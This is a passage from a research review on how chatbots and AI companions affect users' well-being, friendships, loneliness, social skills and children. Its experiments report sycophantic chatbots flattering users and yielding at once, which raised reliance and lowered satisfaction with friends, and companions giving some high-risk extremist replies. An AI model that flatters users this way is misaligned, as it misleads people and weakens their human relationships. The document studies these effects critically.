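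Use at the first survey would be better evidence, because a later move can't have caused it. But earlier use predicted later well-being only through the use that continued to the second survey. The researchers also simulated people's use between the surveys by mixing their earlier and later answers. The link between this simulated use and well-being weakened as they gave the earlier answers more weight. Perhaps the effects of chatbots fade quickly, or perhaps people's current circumstances affect both their use and their well-being.

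Another problem is that 63% of the participants didn't return. Most of them had left the recruitment platform, but heavier users and happier people were also less likely to come back. Such losses can make heavy use look linked to unhappiness when it isn't. Suppose heavy and light users are equally happy, with 50 happy and 50 unhappy people in each group. If only 10 of the happy heavy users return, but 20 of the unhappy heavy users and 20 of each kind of light user do, a third of the returning heavy users will be happy, compared with half of the returning light users.

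The researchers adjusted for dropout by using people's first answers to estimate their chance of returning. That can't correct for later events, such as a new job that made someone happier and too busy for surveys.

The team's earlier survey is hard to reconcile with this one. Zhang and colleagues found that more intensive users of Character.AI had higher well-being, although those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being. In the follow-up, sustained intensive use was also associated with lower well-being. The results may differ because the follow-up accounted for how happy people were at the start, or because the people who returned were a somewhat different group, of whom 52% were single, compared with 41% in the first survey.

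### Confiding in other people

People say they want different things from a friend and a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had 228 people describe a personal situation and rate how important several kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People wanted emotional support, such as understanding and care, much more from a person than from an AI (d = 0.77). They also wanted *esteem support*, which means validation and recognition of their strengths, much more from a person (d = 0.64). They wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both.

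A sycophantic chatbot gave people much of what they said they wanted from friends. When another 391 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot, those who used the sycophantic version reported more emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73) than those who used the neutral one, but not more information. Flattery makes chatbots compete with friends, as well as with search engines and reference books.

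In a third study, 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice, then discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots. Users of the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26). The effect was somewhat larger for people who had named a friend or relative than for those who had named a romantic partner.

Someone who feels they have already talked enough has less reason to ring a friend, but the researchers didn't check whether participants went on to have that conversation. Any missed conversations might also have just repeated earlier ones, in which case little was lost.

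During the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people each week how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one (d = 0.19). The researchers conclude that people became nearly as inclined to ask the sycophantic chatbot as their close friends and family. The shift was no larger among people with weaker social networks.

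A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that people confided less in friends, because they may have become more willing to ask the chatbot while remaining just as willing to ask a friend. The difference appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like a quick response to a pleasant adviser than a slow withdrawal from people. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of the difference and finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48%. These shares overlap because people who feel understood also tend to find a conversation helpful. Feeling more certain about their situation did not explain the difference.

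Surveys of Character.AI users suggest that some people gradually start confiding in chatbots. Among the 331 people in *Living with AI Companions* who were still using chatbots a year later, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots.

People probably tell chatbots some things they would not have told a friend. Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more willing to tell chatbots personal things. Of the conversations with the most personal disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. In one, a user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". That user probably had no one else to tell. Such conversations may be dangerous if the chatbot responds badly,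 but it isn't clear that they replace conversations with other people.

These studies show that flattering chatbots are attractive confidants, but not that people who use them confide less in friends. None of the studies counted how often people confided in friends before and after they began using a chatbot. Researchers could measure this with a short daily diary in which people record whom they told about a problem.

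### Whether other people become less satisfying

In Ibrahim and colleagues' third study, some participants discussed their situation with a sycophantic chatbot and others with a neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make their chosen confidant understand the situation (d = 0.18). A good conversation with the confidant might correct that expectation, but someone who expects a conversation to be hard work may never start it.

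The three-week trial gives some evidence of a longer-term effect. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one (d = 0.20). They were no less sociable, so the difference seems to have been in how they felt about their time with people. Their lower satisfaction probably didn't come from turning against people they had quarrelled with, since the separate 1,099-person experiment found no increase in blame.

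Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the sycophantic version did not feel significantly less understood by other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by people. They rated people only 0.13 points higher, compared with 0.56 points among users of the neutral version. The researchers estimate that this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This fits Turkle's warning about unrealistic expectations better than her warning that people will settle for less.

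The explanation is less certain than the difference. Someone whose friends had let them down that week would probably report less satisfaction and feel less understood by people, which would narrow the gap even if the chatbot had no effect.

The difference in satisfaction also needs confirming, because satisfaction was an exploratory measure, announced in advance but not one of the trial's main outcomes. When a trial measures many things, a difference or two will often appear by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for comparing the sycophantic chatbot with several other groups, but not for the number of outcomes they examined. The no-AI group answered only the surveys at the start and end, and the reported difference is between two chatbots. The neutral chatbot may therefore have made people more satisfied while the sycophantic one did not.

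Other researchers doubt that chatbots make people feel understood the way friends do. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't seem to give people the sense of being known by another person. Ibrahim's participants could agree with him, because people can be understood by someone who doesn't know them. A stranger on a train, for example, may understand exactly why someone dreads a family wedding.

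People in Ibrahim's trial felt slightly better understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, which is harder to reconcile with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where that feeling faded. Ibrahim's chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase didn't come from the chatbot learning about its user. The trials used different models, and Kirk varied how warm the chatbot was while Ibrahim varied how much it agreed with the user, but it isn't obvious why either difference would reverse the trend.

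Guingrich and Graziano's trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, is somewhat more encouraging. They assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. After one week, the Replika group had a stronger desire for social connection, scoring 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The difference was similar after two weeks but was not significant by the end. The groups never differed significantly in loneliness or social health, which covered people's satisfaction with their friendships, relatives and sense of belonging.

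At least for the first two weeks, this evidence goes against Bloom's worry that chatbots will dull the discomfort that pushes lonely people to seek company. But the desire scale asked how much people wanted someone to talk to, support and company "right now". A higher score could mean that chatting had made people keener on company, or that it had left them wanting something Replika couldn't provide. The scale also didn't measure whether they went on to seek company.

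The trial found no difference in social health, but this doesn't contradict Ibrahim's result on satisfaction. Only 155 people finished the trial, about 78 in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.45 or larger and could easily have missed one of 0.20. It also compared ten minutes of Replika with ten minutes of Wordle, so it didn't test what happens when a chatbot replaces time with friends.

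Users may misjudge how a chatbot affects their relationships. In the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends. However, Guingrich and Graziano found no link between how humanlike people thought Replika was and their answers on the social health questionnaire. A company that asks users whether its companion has improved their social lives could therefore get enthusiastic answers even if their social lives have not improved.

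People may still prefer the kind of chatbot that lowered satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' research. In their last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, in random order and without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with 33.3% in an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was objective.

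Each conversation had only three turns, so the votes measure first impressions, and nearly half of the participants chose something else. But a company that relied on these votes would not have learned that users of the winning version might end up slightly less happy with their friends.

### Loneliness and the choice of comparison

Results seem to conflict most sharply on loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and Puntoni (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. This is good evidence that chatbots can be a comfort, since many lonely people spend their evenings watching videos. Participants also underestimated how much talking to the companion would help.

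Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, came to a different conclusion. The trial randomly assigned 296 first-term university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another first-year student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Sam's instructions were to listen, validate feelings and express care. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who texted Sam ended up no less lonely than those who kept a journal.

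The two studies measured loneliness differently. De Freitas and colleagues compared how lonely people felt before and after using a companion, while Li asked about loneliness in general at the start and end of a fortnight. A companion can comfort someone each time they use it without making them less lonely in general. Li's students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in their journals, but this improvement didn't lead to less loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues did find that a companion reduced loneliness over a week of use, so the findings still conflict to some extent. The students' age, the design of Sam or the different measures could explain this.

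The transcripts make the failure more puzzling, because Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day with either kind of partner. But the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards one another. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, because giving it makes them feel that they matter. This supports the argument of Shastry, Fernandes and Gray that people lose something when they have fewer chances to console others.

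Another, simpler explanation is that some of the benefit may have come from meeting a potential friend rather than from the texting itself. Unlike Sam, a fellow student can suggest meeting for lunch. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of those paired with another student exchanged contact details to stay in touch. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting.

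Li's trial shows that the effect of texting Sam depends on what it replaces. A student who texts Sam instead of a classmate misses a chance to become less lonely, but one who would otherwise have written a journal loses nothing and may have a better evening. UBC points out that Sam did not make anyone lonelier. The trial is evidence that students would lose out if chatbots took the place of other people, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers decided who would text whom.

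Over longer periods, the findings depend on the measure used. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict any later change, but feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later.

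The broader measure is more stable, which may make it more trustworthy but also slower to reflect a real change. The results are compatible with a cycle in which isolated people turn to chatbots and then feel slightly more alone. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory. The study followed people's ordinary use without assigning anyone to a chatbot, so something else may have increased both chatbot use and loneliness.

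Research on Replika users has the same difficulty. Researchers at Aalto University compared Reddit posts by Replika users with posts by other people and found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts among the Replika users. Many of the 18 companion users the researchers interviewed had turned to AI during periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Such troubles could explain both the posts and the use of Replika, although the university presents the findings as causal evidence.

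People with the fewest alternatives may have the most to gain from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that using Character.AI for companionship weakened the link between a small social network and low well-being, but their single survey can't show how those users would have felt without the chatbot. Dunn, who supervised both Li's trial and the year-long study, thinks companion chatbots could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as some older adults. Most of Li's students weren't very lonely to begin with, and they lived among thousands of possible friends. A trial with housebound people could compare a chatbot with a daily call from a volunteer and with no extra company, which is the current situation for many of them.

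## Whether social skills weaken or improve

Social skills such as apologising can weaken even in people who see their friends as often as ever. Critics fear that people who talk to agreeable chatbots will lose these skills through lack of practice, while defenders hope people will use chatbots to practise them.

### The disuse argument

The critics' argument has three steps:

1. People keep up their social skills by using them on others, whose reactions show what went well and what didn't.
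2. Talking to an agreeable chatbot gives little of this practice, and sending a reply that a chatbot wrote gives even less.
3. People who use chatbots in these ways have fewer of the conversations that would have given them practice.

The second step works differently for each skill.

| Skill | Practice it needs | How a chatbot can remove the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading others | Guessing a person's mood from their face, tone or silence, and finding out if the guess was right | A companion puts its supposed feelings into words, and an assistant will interpret a friend's message for the user |
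| Disagreeing | Saying something unwelcome and putting up with the reaction | An agreeable chatbot gives way almost at once |
| Apologising | Admitting fault without knowing how the other person will take it | A chatbot may tell the user that no apology is needed, or write one |
| Comforting | Attending to someone else's trouble and leaving one's own aside | A chatbot has no troubles of its own, and it can write the message of sympathy |

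Adults have had decades of practice at social skills such as apologising, and nobody knows whether those skills weaken with disuse. They may last, as the ability to ride a bicycle usually does after ten years without riding, or they may fade, as spoken French does after ten years without speaking it.

The third step depends on how rare the conversation is. Most people make small talk every day, so a few chats with a chatbot will hardly reduce their practice at it. Serious apologies and breakups are much less common. If a man faces five difficult conversations a year and has a chatbot write his side of two, he loses 40% of his practice at them, though he spends almost as much time with people as before. The small reduction in contact that Zhao and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to how much of this practice people lose.

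People's social skills can also get worse if they practise the wrong thing. A man who talks about himself to a companion app for an hour every evening, and never gets a bored look, could make a habit of it. This could happen even if he spent as much time with his friends as before, so this version of the argument doesn't depend on the third step.

An experiment on trainee counsellors suggests that social skills can change quickly. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, had 94 novices practise by text with simulated patients during a 75-minute session. Half also got AI feedback on what they had written. Those who practised without feedback became less empathetic (d = −0.52), and the feedback group did better than them on empathy (d = 0.72).

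The researchers' explanation is that the simulated patients were sceptical when counsellors offered solutions, so the counsellors offered fewer. But the patients reacted in much the same way to empathetic and unempathetic remarks, so counsellors without feedback gradually stopped trying to be empathetic. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because the group that received feedback did the same session without getting worse. Companion apps could have a similar effect if they stay warm however little interest the user shows in them. However, software scored the counsellors, and only on their conversations with simulated patients. The counsellors may have learned what worked on those patients, then returned to their usual behaviour with real people.

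### What would count as evidence

A convincing trial would randomly assign people either to use chatbots as they ordinarily would for months or to go without, and test how well they deal with other people before and after. Participants might break bad news to an actor, or try to settle a real disagreement with their partner. Observers who didn't know which group each participant was in would score recordings of these conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group. With two recordings per person, the observers would have about 1,600 conversations to score.

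As of December 2026, no known trial of this kind had tested companion apps or general-purpose assistants. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* has the closest design. It compared Replika with word games, but participants rated their own social competence. The researchers also recorded interviews with each participant on the first and last days. Observers could in principle score those recordings for conversational skill, although an interview gives people little chance to disagree with or comfort anyone.

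Self-ratings are a poor substitute for observed performance. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues asked 968 Americans to comfort AI characters who had, for example, lost a job or a relative. Afterwards, 87% thought they had done quite a bit or more to show that they understood. A language model scored the transcripts and rated 9% of participants as having done so effectively.

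That gap could just mean that the scoring was strict. More seriously, people's ratings of themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in their scores, so those who thought they had done well were hardly more likely to have done so. The scoring seems reasonable, since human readers mostly agreed with it about which conversations were better. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people believed they had communicated empathy because they had felt it. Asking chatbot users in a survey whether their social skills have changed is therefore an almost useless way to measure skill, whichever way they answer.

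Willingness to apologise, satisfaction with friends and a preference for talking to an AI or a person don't measure social skill. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) uses a 28-day trial of ChatGPT to study whether people would choose to talk to an AI or a person about personal issues, but someone who prefers the AI may be as good at talking to people as before.

One small trial did test performance, though with a robot and autistic children. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, studied 40 children aged five to nine who already had a Qrobot, a talking desktop robot shaped like a penguin. Half kept it for eight weeks, and the parents of the other half put it away. On a test of recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes, those without the robot improved from 13.8 to 16.6 out of 28, while those who kept it fell from 13.8 to 13.3.

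Parents also reported that the children without the robot became more interested in people and more empathetic. The children who kept it became less anxious. One parent said their son could answer the robot's questions about emotions correctly but often seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried.

This fits the disuse argument, but the evidence is weak. Only 37 children had usable results at the end. The parents knew whether the robot was in the cupboard, and the gap in their ratings of social motivation was so large (d = 1.75) that their expectations probably account for some of it. In 11 of the 18 families that finished without the robot, adults also began doing more with the child, such as reading together or playing outside. As with the preteens at Uhls's outdoor camp, the extra time with people may have helped more than the device's removal. Qrobot is also much simpler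 than a modern chatbot.

### Rehearsal and coaching

The evidence for improvement is better, but it comes from tools that researchers built for teaching. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) describes a program in which the user argues by text with a simulated person, such as a colleague angry about a promotion. The program labels the strategy of each message as "interests" if it addresses what each side needs, "rights" if it appeals to rules, or "power" if it uses threats or insults. It also suggests other messages the user could have sent and predicts the reply to each.

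Forty people got a four-minute video and a written summary of these strategies, and 20 of them, chosen at random, also practised with the program. Nobody had more than 25 minutes of training. Each person then had a text argument, ten messages a side, with a researcher who didn't know which group they were in. On average, people who had practised appealed to interests 3.0 times and proposed solutions 2.9 times, compared with 1.5 times for each in the other group. They resorted to power an average of once, compared with 2.9 times in the other group.

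The participants who practised did not score significantly higher on a quiz about the strategies, so practice seems to have helped them more with using the strategies than with naming them. Oddly, they described themselves afterwards as more forceful and less yielding than the other group did, which is another reason to distrust self-ratings.

This is evidence of carry-over to a human partner, but the test was very favourable. The argument came straight after the training, and the researcher followed the same theory of conflict, softening when people repeatedly cooperated and retaliating when they didn't. The participants also had nothing at stake. People who can stay constructive with a stranger for ten messages may still shout at a sibling over an old grievance.

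The researchers also found that an ordinary model was a poor partner for practising conflict. When they simply told GPT-4 to play someone in a conflict, it soon began offering solutions even if the user had offered none. When they had it first estimate how likely the conflict was to escalate, it hardly gave way whatever the user did. It became useful only when they also had it plan its strategy. There is therefore a real risk that a simulated boss will agree to a raise at the first request. Newer models may play the part better, but training on users' approval does not particularly encourage them to resist the user's requests.

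Kumar and colleagues tested coaching on a larger scale. Participants comforted three AI characters for about four minutes each. Between conversations, some got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human coach, some got both, and the rest got neither. Compared with no coaching, scores rose by 0.55 standard deviations with the videos, 0.98 with the AI coach and 1.26 with both. The AI coach most often told people to acknowledge the other person's feelings, ask more questions and stop giving unsolicited advice.

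These effects are large, but they look smaller by other measures. Of the people who had the AI coach, 22% improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 3% of those who had no coaching. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an outside reader would prefer a coached person's later conversation about two thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to readers' actual choices implies about 58%, where 50% would mean no preference. Every conversation was with an AI, so the experiment can't show whether a grieving friend would have felt any better.

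Both this experiment and the one on counsellors suggest that feedback matters more than practice. Kumar's participants barely changed when they practised without feedback. Louie's counsellors became less empathetic without it, while those who received it improved at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said (d between 0.32 and 0.39). People who chat with a companion chatbot every night get plenty of practice, but usually no feedback on habits such as interrupting or changing the subject.

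The best test of whether gains from weeks of chatbot use carry over to conversations with people was a trial of Noora, a chatbot that Lynn Koegel, Monica Lam and colleagues at Stanford built to teach empathetic responses. Noora presents a statement that calls for empathy, the user replies, and it comments on the reply. Thirty autistic people aged 11 to 35 took part. Half used Noora for four weeks, with a target of ten statements a day, five days a week, while the other half waited their turn. Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* explains that the team also sampled natural conversation before and after to check for carry-over.

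*AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, reports that participants' empathetic responses improved significantly. According to PsyPost, the chatbot helped autistic adults communicate better face to face. This trial is the closest anyone has come to the right kind of test, but it had only 30 participants, covered one narrow skill and used a comparison group that got no training. A human coach might have done as well or better.

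The result is a little surprising, because short drills often fail to help people outside the classroom. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) cites an analysis of 52 studies of social skills training, in which realism was among the strongest predictors of whether gains carried over. On that evidence, a full argument with a stubborn partner should prepare people better than a series of single replies.

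Noora is also very different from an engagement-tuned companion. Humans checked its opening statements, it doesn't hold open-ended conversations, and Koegel told PsyPost that it was "not designed to be a 'friend' replacement". In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, she recommends having an expert in the room to make sure the AI is teaching communication. Older research on robots also suggests that guidance matters. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a trial of 73 autistic children in which therapy that included a robot improved social communication more than the same therapy without one. The Qrobot families, by contrast, had a robot but no therapist.

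None of these trials recruited people for being socially anxious, although defenders of chatbots often say such people are likely to benefit. An anxious person may know what to say at a party but be too frightened to go. Rehearsing with a chatbot could help them work up to going or give them a comfortable way to put it off, so a trial would need to check whether they went.

### What users say they gained and lost

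Interviews can suggest how chatbots change people's skills, but not how often they do. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. They recruited participants mostly through social media and online communities, so the group doesn't represent users in general.

One woman called her relationship with a Replika companion "a trial run". The chatbot told her that she was funnier and cleverer than she thought, and she said she then made many good friends at college whom she might otherwise have felt too awkward to approach. This sounds more like a gain in confidence than in skill, but confidence leads to practice. However, she had stopped calling her existing friends while the relationship lasted. Many people also make friends when they start college, so she might have made these friends anyway.

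Another woman said that some of her social skills had improved and others had weakened. She had grown up in a family where people lashed out when frustrated. Her companion on Character.AI kept asking how she felt, and she said this taught her to pause before acting and made her more patient with other people. But she also found it harder to comfort anyone, because she had grown used to receiving validation without giving any. If she is right, the companion gave her practice in noticing her own feelings but not in comforting others. A young man in the same study said that he never really asked his AI partner how she felt.

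*From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice about dealing with others. With friends, partners and family, they generally disliked using the chatbot's wording because it sounded artificial, so they took its ideas and wrote their own messages. This gives users more practice than sending a ready-made reply. One teacher noticed that the chatbot always expressed empathy before giving advice, and she began doing the same in her own conversations.

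A blind man in the study wanted to attend his grandfather's funeral, but his parents refused to let him, and he believed they saw him as a burden. The chatbot suggested that they were afraid the grief would overwhelm him. This was a guess, but he hadn't considered it before. He became more willing to talk to his parents, and said it brought him closer to his family. However, someone who asks for such guesses every time may get less practice at making their own.

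About half of the participants saw little or no effect on their relationships. Those who said AI had helped tended to use it less over time. Some said they had learned to handle similar situations themselves, while others were wary of relying on it too much. One woman who thought AI made her sound like a good communicator wondered whether she would still be one without it.

The decline is encouraging, since people stop needing a good teacher once they have learned. But it may also have happened because users' problems went away. For example, a man who had asked AI how to win over his girlfriend probably had fewer questions once they were together.

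If people who learn social skills from a chatbot then stop using it, a company that chooses between versions by return rates could reject the version that teaches best. It would count a woman who left after learning to handle arguments with her mother as a lost user.

### When each outcome is likelier

People's social skills are more likely to improve if the chatbot resists them when they argue badly or tells them what they did wrong, and if they then try the skill with a person. There is good evidence that such tools improve people's performance within the tool over about an hour. The evidence that these gains carry over to conversations with people comes mainly from the trials of Rehearsal and Noora, which had 70 participants in total.

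Skills are more likely to weaken when a chatbot writes the messages a person dreads writing, or stays warm however little attention the user pays to other people. People with few others to talk to are probably at more risk, because friends and colleagues can supply some of the practice and criticism that the chatbot doesn't. All this is much less certain, because it rests on a plausible argument, a change seen over one hour in trainee counsellors, a small trial of a robot and a few people's self-reports.

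Someone who had a chatbot write every apology for ten years would probably be worse at apologising than someone who had written their own. But nobody has measured the difference, and it could easily be too small to notice in a person who uses a chatbot occasionally and argues with their family as usual.

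## Whether children and teenagers are affected differently

The main reason to expect chatbots to affect minors differently is that minors are still learning social skills. A child who lets a chatbot write his apologies from the age of ten might never learn to apologise well, whereas an adult who does the same learned to apologise before he had a chatbot. Some features of childhood may protect minors, though.

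### Why age might matter

Children practise getting along with others largely in friendships, which either child can end. A nine-year-old who insists on choosing every game may lose his friends, whereas his mother will put up with him. In adolescence friends matter more and adults step in less often, so teenagers have to settle more of their quarrels themselves. A companion app that plays whatever the child picks and never ends the friendship doesn't teach children to compromise or settle quarrels.

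The argument extends to much younger children. Axios' *Chatbots' new job* (2025) points out that chatbots trained to please are unlikely to say "no", a word small children need to learn to deal with. Most toddlers hear it many times a day from their parents, so a chatbot would have to take up much of the day to make a difference. The World Economic Forum's *Our children risk learning to be human from a machine* (2026) warns that companions for preschoolers will come from an industry that already earns money from young children's engagement and whose products occupy these children for more than two hours a day on average.

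Teenagers also care a great deal about approval. In 2005 the psychologists Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had people play a driving game either alone or in front of others their own age. Teenagers took far more risks when others were watching, while adults over 24 drove much the same either way. If a chatbot's approval works like a friend's, its flattery should affect a 14-year-old more than a 40-year-old. But a teenager may want her classmates' approval because it affects whom she sits with at lunch, which a chatbot's approval does not. Researchers could test whether flattery affects teenagers more by giving them and adults the same flattering replies.

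School may protect children more than critics think. An adult who works from home can avoid almost everyone who annoys him, but a pupil spends about six hours a day with classmates she didn't choose. This might be one reason Downey and Gibbs found no general decline in American children's social skills as screens became more common. A pupil who talks to a chatbot for half an hour in the evening still gets most of her practice at dealing with other people, although the chatbot can give her bad advice about her classmates.

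### How many minors use chatbots for company

Most children in Britain now use chatbots, mainly for other things. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, puts children's use well ahead of adults', which is about two thirds. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from Children of the Digital Age, reports that Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, and that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* instead gives the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17, and adds that 35% of child users use chatbots daily.

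Estimates of how many young people use AI for companionship range from about a tenth to half or more, mostly because surveys count different things. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, defines AI companions in *Talking to machines* (2026) as products marketed primarily for friendship, emotional support, romance or relief from loneliness. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, described them to the teenagers it surveyed in 2025 as digital friends or characters made for conversations that feel personal. The polling company Gallup counted young people who said they had used AI as a companion, according to Gault (2026), *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

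| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, 2026 | UK chatbot users aged 8–17 | Using a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | 9% |
| eSafety, 2026 | Australian teenagers | Using a product marketed as a companion | about 10% |
| Gallup, 2026 | People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Americans aged 13–17 | Regularly using a digital friend or character | about half |

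Ofcom's 9% is a share of chatbot users, so it amounts to about 7% of all children online. Gallup's sample was older and included adults, but differences in age or nationality don't easily explain gaps this wide. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK have used an AI companion* gives a higher figure still, but it counts young people who had ever used one. A newspaper could therefore cite a survey for the claim that a tenth of teenagers have AI companions or for the claim that most do.

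Asking what children do with chatbots is more informative than asking about companion chatbots. *Who's Raising Our Children* (Leaver, 2026) describes an eSafety survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, recruited through their parents. The survey found that 54% had used AI for personal or social reasons, such as talking about feelings or asking what to do in a particular situation. Most of those who discussed personal issues had first come to it for something else, such as homework or entertainment. A parent who forbids Replika but allows ChatGPT for maths may therefore still be allowing most of the personal and social use that the survey found.

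Gallup's figures also imply that roughly four in five AI companion users, or more, had a strong in-person friendship. About 93% of its more than 16,000 respondents reported at least one. Even if the other 7% all used an AI companion, they would be only about a fifth of the 33% who did. Companion users were lonelier on average, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led to the use, the use affected people's social lives, or something else explains both.

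Young people don't seem to rate these relationships very highly either. In most of the countries, they were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low, though nearly half of Australian users rated theirs highly, compared with 12% in Poland. Still, Children and Screens' *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth* reports that nearly a third of teenagers find conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with people.

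### Whom children ask about other people

In an experiment published in September 2026, Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University tested whether children would ask a chatbot or a parent to explain other people's behaviour. The participants were 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child had a parent on the phone in a nearby room and ChatGPT's voice mode on a tablet, and chose which of them should answer each of 21 questions. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the experiment in detail.

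Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon. Seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word. The other seven were about interpreting people, such as why someone might keep staring at you in silence. The researchers scored each set from −7, if the child always chose the parent, to +7, if the child always chose the AI. The scores imply these average numbers of questions, out of seven, for which children chose the AI:

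| Questions about | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Other people | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The researchers correctly predicted the results for facts and for the child's own life, but made no prediction about other people. Children treated questions about other people much like factual questions, such as those about the moon, even though 82% of them said the AI could make mistakes. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

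That remark also suggests that the finding may not extend to questions about people the child knows. The question about someone staring could be about anybody. But if a girl wants to know why her friend Elsa has stopped talking to her, her mother may know that Elsa's parents are separating, and the girl may realise that her mother is the better person to ask. Children chose their parents when the answer depended on knowing the child personally, so they might do the same when it depends on knowing the child's friends.

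The set-up also favoured the AI somewhat. Children first chatted with it for about five minutes, and it had been given their names and interests, while a parent's voice on the phone was familiar. The researchers didn't ask why children chose as they did. The experiment measured whom children consult, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's answers make them better or worse at understanding people. Astor and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI could influence the words and concepts with which children learn to think about others. A parent who says "maybe she's shy, or maybe she's cross, let's see tomorrow" is also teaching the child to accept not knowing.

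Older children also ask chatbots about the wider world. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) cites a Pew survey from February in which about one in five Americans aged 13 to 17 had got news from chatbots. It also describes tests in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, held 180 conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The institute's researchers rated about one in thirty replies from mainstream systems as high-risk. These replies were more common from companions than from assistants, and became more common as conversations went on. They tended to support conspiracy theories rather than violence. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the rate is weak evidence of what an ordinary teenager sees, but a lonely boy who blames girls for rejecting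 him might ask something similar.

### Teenagers who rely on companions

The fullest account of heavy use by teenagers comes from their own posts. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for words suggesting attachment, distress or overuse. They used a language model to pick out posts probably written by people aged 13 to 17, and analysed quotations from 3,930 of them.

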